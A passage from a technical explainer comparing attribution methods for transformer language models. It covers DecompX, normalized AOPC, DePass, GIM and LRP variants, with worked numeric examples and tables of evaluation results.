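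Huang and Chan also run their tests in two ways. In one, the model recomputes its attention weights for the masked input, as in ordinary masking tests. In the other, it keeps the weights it computed for the original text. The second is closer to DecompX, which holds the attention weights fixed. An ordinary masking test also measures the effect a token has by redirecting attention.

### Limits that depend on the model

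AOPC depends on the model as well as on the attributions. Edin and colleagues show this with two linear functions of four inputs, all equal to 1. The inputs contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the output of the first function, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 to the output of the second. Removing the inputs in order from largest contribution to smallest gives an AOPC of 0.75 for the first function and 0.90 for the second. Both attributions are perfect, but the second function scores higher because more of its output comes from one input.

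Real models vary too. On very short Yelp reviews, the highest AOPC that any ordering could reach was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each result between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and input:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

For texts of up to twelve words, they find the limits by trying every ordering. For longer texts, they use beam search, which extends only the most promising orderings at each step.

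On the longer Yelp reviews, DecompX's normalized comprehensiveness was 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB film reviews. So even the best method covered less than half of the available range for RoBERTa. Edin and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa model violates assumptions that attribution methods share, such as that inputs are independent, but they haven't confirmed this.

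This objection does little to weaken the comparisons in the 2023 table between methods on the same model. The rescaling can't change the order of the methods for a single input. It can change their order only when scores are averaged over many inputs, and Edin and colleagues found that it rarely did. The objection matters more for comparisons across columns, so the higher AOPC on MNLI than on QNLI doesn't show that DecompX explains the MNLI model more faithfully.

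### Interacting tokens and the Value Zeroing dispute

Masking also works poorly for tokens that can stand in for each other. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", and either is enough for a negative verdict, removing one has no effect on the prediction, but removing both changes it. If each word's score matches its separate effect, which is zero, the scores can't add up to the joint effect.

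AOPC handles this better than a test that masks each token on its own, because it keeps earlier tokens masked as it masks more. If a method ranks "dreadful" and "awful" next to each other, the effect appears as soon as the second is masked. The highest possible AOPC still depends on how the inputs interact. In another of Edin and colleagues' examples, it is 0.6 when either of two inputs is enough and 0.925 when the function needs both.

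Modarressi and colleagues and the developers of Value Zeroing also disagree about using leave-one-out, which removes one token at a time, as a standard for judging other methods. Value Zeroing, a rival method, sets a token's representation inside the model to zero and measures the effect. One reason to distrust leave-one-out is that it can miss the importance of redundant words. If a text contains both "dreadful" and "awful", removing either one may barely change the prediction, so a method that correctly credits both would score worse. Value Zeroing and leave-one-out also both work by deletion, so agreement between them may reflect their similarity more than the faithfulness of either.

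Critics have made the same complaint about masking metrics in general, including AOPC. They argue that each metric is in effect an attribution method, and may give higher scores to methods that resemble it. DecompX gains no obvious advantage from this, because it never masks anything. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) tests methods, including a descendant of ALTI, without masking. It uses sentences with annotated answers, where the grammatical subject determines the form of the verb. But this test assumes that a model which picks the right verb form did so because of the subject.

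## What the decomposition holds fixed, and what later methods change

Many different sets of scores add up exactly to the logit, so the faithfulness of DecompX's scores depends on how it divides each step's output among the input tokens. It treats the attention weights, the layer-normalization standard deviations and the activation slopes as fixed, although all three depend on the tokens in the real model.

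### Attention weights

Suppose a review has one positive word, which would add 2 to the logit if [CLS] gave it full attention, and one negative word, which would add −2. A third word affects [CLS] in an early layer so that [CLS] later puts a weight of 0.9 on the positive word and 0.1 on the negative one. The logit is then 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. Without the third word, the weights would be swapped and the logit would be −1.6.

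DecompX's scores are complete, with 1.8 for the positive word and −0.2 for the negative word. But if the third word's only effect is to redirect attention, it gets a score of zero, even though it decided the outcome.

*DePass* has the same limitation. It follows the information that attention moves, but not the queries and keys, the vectors whose products determine the attention weights. Splitting those products would take a lot of computation. With 25 tokens, a query and a key would each have 25 parts, so a single attention score would have 625 terms.

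### The normalization scale

The two-token worked example shows what can happen when the standard deviation is free to change. DecompX attributes a quarter of the logit to token 2. Removing token 2's part just before the normalization leaves (3, 0, 3, 0). The standard deviation falls from 2 to 1.5, and the normalized vector becomes (1, −1, 1, −1). The GELU unit still receives 1, so the logit doesn't change. The normalization has enlarged token 1's part by exactly enough to replace token 2's contribution.

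Token 2 then deserves either a quarter of the credit or none, depending on what the score is for. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* for holding the standard deviation fixed, because this kind of compensation makes important components look unimportant. Their method, GIM, modifies the gradient to do this.

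They also tested GIM without freezing the normalization. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, comprehensiveness for Llama-3.2 1B fell from 0.69 to 0.36. Results also got worse for most other combinations of model and dataset. The main exception was Qwen-2.5 3B, whose comprehensiveness usually rose, for example from 0.63 to 0.81 on HateXplain. Freezing the normalization thus looks like a reasonable default, although these tests used decoder models and a different attribution method.

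### One slope for all the parts

If a GELU unit receives 4 from one token and −3.9 from another, its total input is 0.1 and its output is 0.054. DecompX multiplies each contribution by the ratio of output to input, 0.54, so it attributes 2.16 to the first token and −2.11 to the second. Removing the second contribution would raise the output to about 4, while removing the first would lower it by only 0.054.

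Neither score matches the effect of removing that token. But the two removal effects, 0.054 and −3.95, don't add up to the output, so no pair of scores that does could match both. The Shapley value, a standard compromise from game theory, averages each input's effect over the possible orders of removal. It gives 2.03 and −1.97, close to DecompX's scores.

Modarressi and colleagues acknowledge that a separate slope for each part might describe the activation function more accurately, but they wanted a simple rule that preserves the sum. Their ablation suggests that even this rule is much better than ignoring the FFN. Without the FFN, DecompX's AOPC fell from 0.627 to 0.494 on SST-2, though it hardly changed on QNLI.

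Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, call DecompX's treatment a coarse linear approximation. They use integrated gradients instead, with a baseline of zero, and describe the result as a decomposition without approximation. For a unit with total input S, their formula gives a part xⱼ

xⱼ × ∫₀¹ f′(αS) dα = xⱼ × f(S)/S, because f(0) = 0.

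This is the slope DecompX uses. The two rules give identical results whenever the parts add up to the unit's whole input, as they do under AbsDot. The disagreement is therefore about how to describe the rule, and the derivation from integrated gradients justifies DecompX better than the original paper does.

The two methods differ in what they do next. Kobayashi and colleagues measure the norms of the parts within each layer to see how each component changes the mixture of tokens. They find that the FFN tends to strengthen links between pieces of a word or between words in a fixed expression, and that the surrounding residual connection and normalization weaken its effects. An analysis that included the FFN but stopped before the second normalization could therefore exaggerate the FFN's influence.

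### How DePass divides the FFN

DePass makes a real change. If token m contributes aₘ to a unit, its share of the output is

exp(aₘ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ).

This is a softmax, the function that also turns attention scores into weights. The shares are positive and add up to 1, so this split is complete too. For the unit that receives 4 and −3.9, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Token contributing 4 | Token contributing −3.9 |
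|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 2.16 | −2.11 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 2.16 | −2.11 |
| Shapley value | 2.03 | −1.97 |
| DePass | 0.054 | 0.00002 |

DePass avoids the large opposing scores, but it also hides the second token's role in holding the output down.

The softmax gives a share of a unit's output even to tokens that contribute nothing to it. If one token out of 100 contributes 1 and the others contribute 0, that token gets only 2.7% of the output and the other 99 share the rest. The result also depends on how finely one divides the text. In one of the paper's examples, "Catal" and "onia" score 6.16 and 1.27 separately, but "Catalonia" scores 6.38 when DePass treats it as a single piece from the start. With DecompX's shared slope, a word's score is always the sum of its pieces' scores if one leaves out the biases.

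DePass nevertheless did well in masking tests on Llama-2-13b-chat, where the tasks were completing factual statements and working out which of two people a sentence refers to. Masking the tokens DePass ranked highest affected the prediction much more than masking those chosen by gradient-based methods or by attention. When only the top tokens were kept, all the methods performed similarly.

DecompX was not among the baselines. In the closest comparison, in an appendix, the researchers replaced the softmax with a "linear-weighted" rule that appears to be DecompX's slope. On factual statements with Llama-2-7b-chat, masking the top 10% of tokens reduced the probability of the right answer by 80.8% with the softmax and 59.4% with the linear rule. Keeping only the top half of the tokens reduced it by 81.6% and 92.3%, respectively. The softmax did better on both tests, since a larger drop is better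 in the first and a smaller drop is better in the second.

This is the best available evidence against the shared slope, but it comes from one model and one dataset. The result also may not hold for the classifiers DecompX was built for, because Llama's FFN, unlike BERT's, multiplies two projections of its input together.

### Gradient×input and layer-wise relevance propagation

A token's NoBias score equals its gradient×input in a network with these three quantities frozen. In the worked example, the frozen network's gradient for token 1 is (0.3155, −0.9465, 0.3155, 0.3155). The dot product of this gradient with the token's vector (2, 0, 2, 0) is 1.262, which is the token's NoBias score.

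One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, can therefore produce the NoBias scores for one class without storing any parts. This might have prevented the memory failures that Ferreira and colleagues had on long reviews. AbsDot scores can't be computed this way because a token's share of a bias is not a fixed multiple of the token's input. The share involves an absolute value and depends on every other token's part.

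The forward pass gives the parts of the vector at every position and the scores for all classes. Getting these parts from gradients would take one backward pass per vector entry, or 393,216 passes for the final layer of BERT-base on a 512-token text.

The DePass experiments show that tracing a vector back to tokens at other positions can be useful. When Llama-2-7b-chat was given prompts containing false statements, its accuracy fell to 10%. A trained classifier then flagged the positions where the model's internal vectors were classified as "untruthful". Masking the tokens at those positions raised accuracy to 26%. Masking the same number of tokens, chosen because they had contributed most to those vectors according to DePass, raised it to 43%. However, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, masking the tokens at the flagged positions worked better for both Qwen models.

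The equality between NoBias and gradient×input also connects DecompX to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method first developed for image classifiers. LRP starts with the logit and works backward, dividing each unit's "relevance" among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) showed that ordinary gradient×input does not preserve the total relevance in attention heads, so some heads can get too much or too little weight. It then adapted LRP to transformers by treating the attention weights and standard deviations as constants.

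*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* proves that this version of LRP equals gradient×input in a modified network. That network replaces the activation function f(u) with u times a constant equal to f(u)/u, which is again DecompX's slope. It follows directly from the equations that DecompX's NoBias scores are LRP scores computed in the forward direction, although the paper doesn't draw this connection. Tests of LRP are therefore relevant to DecompX.

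### Is it better to let attention vary?

AttnLRP, a later variant, gives credit to attention weights. Where a weight multiplies a value vector, AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between them, then propagates the weight's half back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

*A Close Look* compared the two versions on its verb-agreement sentences, checking whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens:

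| Model | LRP (fixed attention) | AttnLRP | Gradient×input |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.292 |
| BERT-large | 0.560 | 0.641 | 0.212 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.262 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.321 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.365 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.377 |

The gap between the first and last columns is large, even though LRP differs from gradient×input only in what it holds fixed. Holding all three quantities fixed together makes the scores far better on this test. Letting attention vary as AttnLRP does improves the scores further for BERT and Llama but worsens them for GPT-2, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

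Another comparison on BERT favors fixed attention. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how well scores from fixed attention and from AttnLRP correlated with the effect of removing one token at a time. On SST sentiment data, the correlation was 0.52 with fixed attention and 0.22 with AttnLRP. On longer IMDB reviews the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Fixing the attention weights helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP could be better in the early ones.

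The difference between the two BERT results may come from the tasks. Every verb sentence contains at least one misleading noun of the opposite number, so the model has to direct its attention to the right noun, and fixed attention leaves that step out. Sentiment may depend more on the words themselves. The evaluation measures also differ. One is leave-one-out, which Modarressi and colleagues reject because it misses redundant words. When You and colleagues masked tokens cumulatively instead, AttnLRP did slightly better on SST, and fixed attention did slightly better on IMDB.

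AttnLRP also has a problem in principle, because its explanation can depend on the order in which the network multiplies numbers, even when the function is the same. You et al. illustrate this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, equal splitting gives the three numbers 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. In both cases, setting any one of the numbers to zero makes the product zero.

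Ordinary gradients through the softmax fail in another way, which Edin, Christensen and colleagues call attention self-repair. Suppose three positions have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. If we suppress the attention score of one of the first two positions, the softmax moves that position's weight to the other and the output stays at 1. The gradient for each score is therefore zero, even though suppressing both would change the output. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset.

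DecompX would sensibly give each of the two values 0.5 here, but it would still give no credit to whatever directed attention to them. GIM flattens the softmax when computing gradients, in an attempt to recover that credit. This approximates the effect of changing several attention scores at once. Removing this step usually made less difference than unfreezing the normalization. There is good reason to give credit for redirecting attention, but there is no settled way to assign it.

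### Memory and reach

For a text of 512 tokens, with vectors of width 768 and 32-bit numbers, the parts in one layer take about 0.8 GB of memory. Inside the FFN, where BERT-base's vectors are four times as wide, they take 3.2 GB. A program can discard one layer's parts after computing the next layer's.

Under NoBias, the tokens' parts never affect one another, so a program could process them one at a time, which would use less memory but take longer. AbsDot needs all the parts together to calculate each one's share of the bias. DePass has a similar storage problem and processes components in groups when memory runs short.

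Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX only on English text classification with encoder models. They recommend further evaluation before using it for other languages or tasks, and say they lacked the resources to test GPT-2 and T5. DePass shows that the equations extend to decoders, but the tests on encoders don't establish that the scores are faithful for decoders too.

### Two reuses

DecompX can be extended to dense retrievers, which rank documents by the dot product of a query vector and a document vector. If the query vector is fixed, each document token's share of the score is the dot product of the query vector and that token's part of the document vector. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) used DecompX to look for biases in these models in a preliminary analysis of 60 failures. A sample of that size can suggest which biases to test for, but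 not how common they are.

Another use is prompt shortening, as in *FrugalPrompt*. Faithfulness to the scoring model is not enough here, because a different model may receive the shortened prompt and depend on words that the scoring model could do without.
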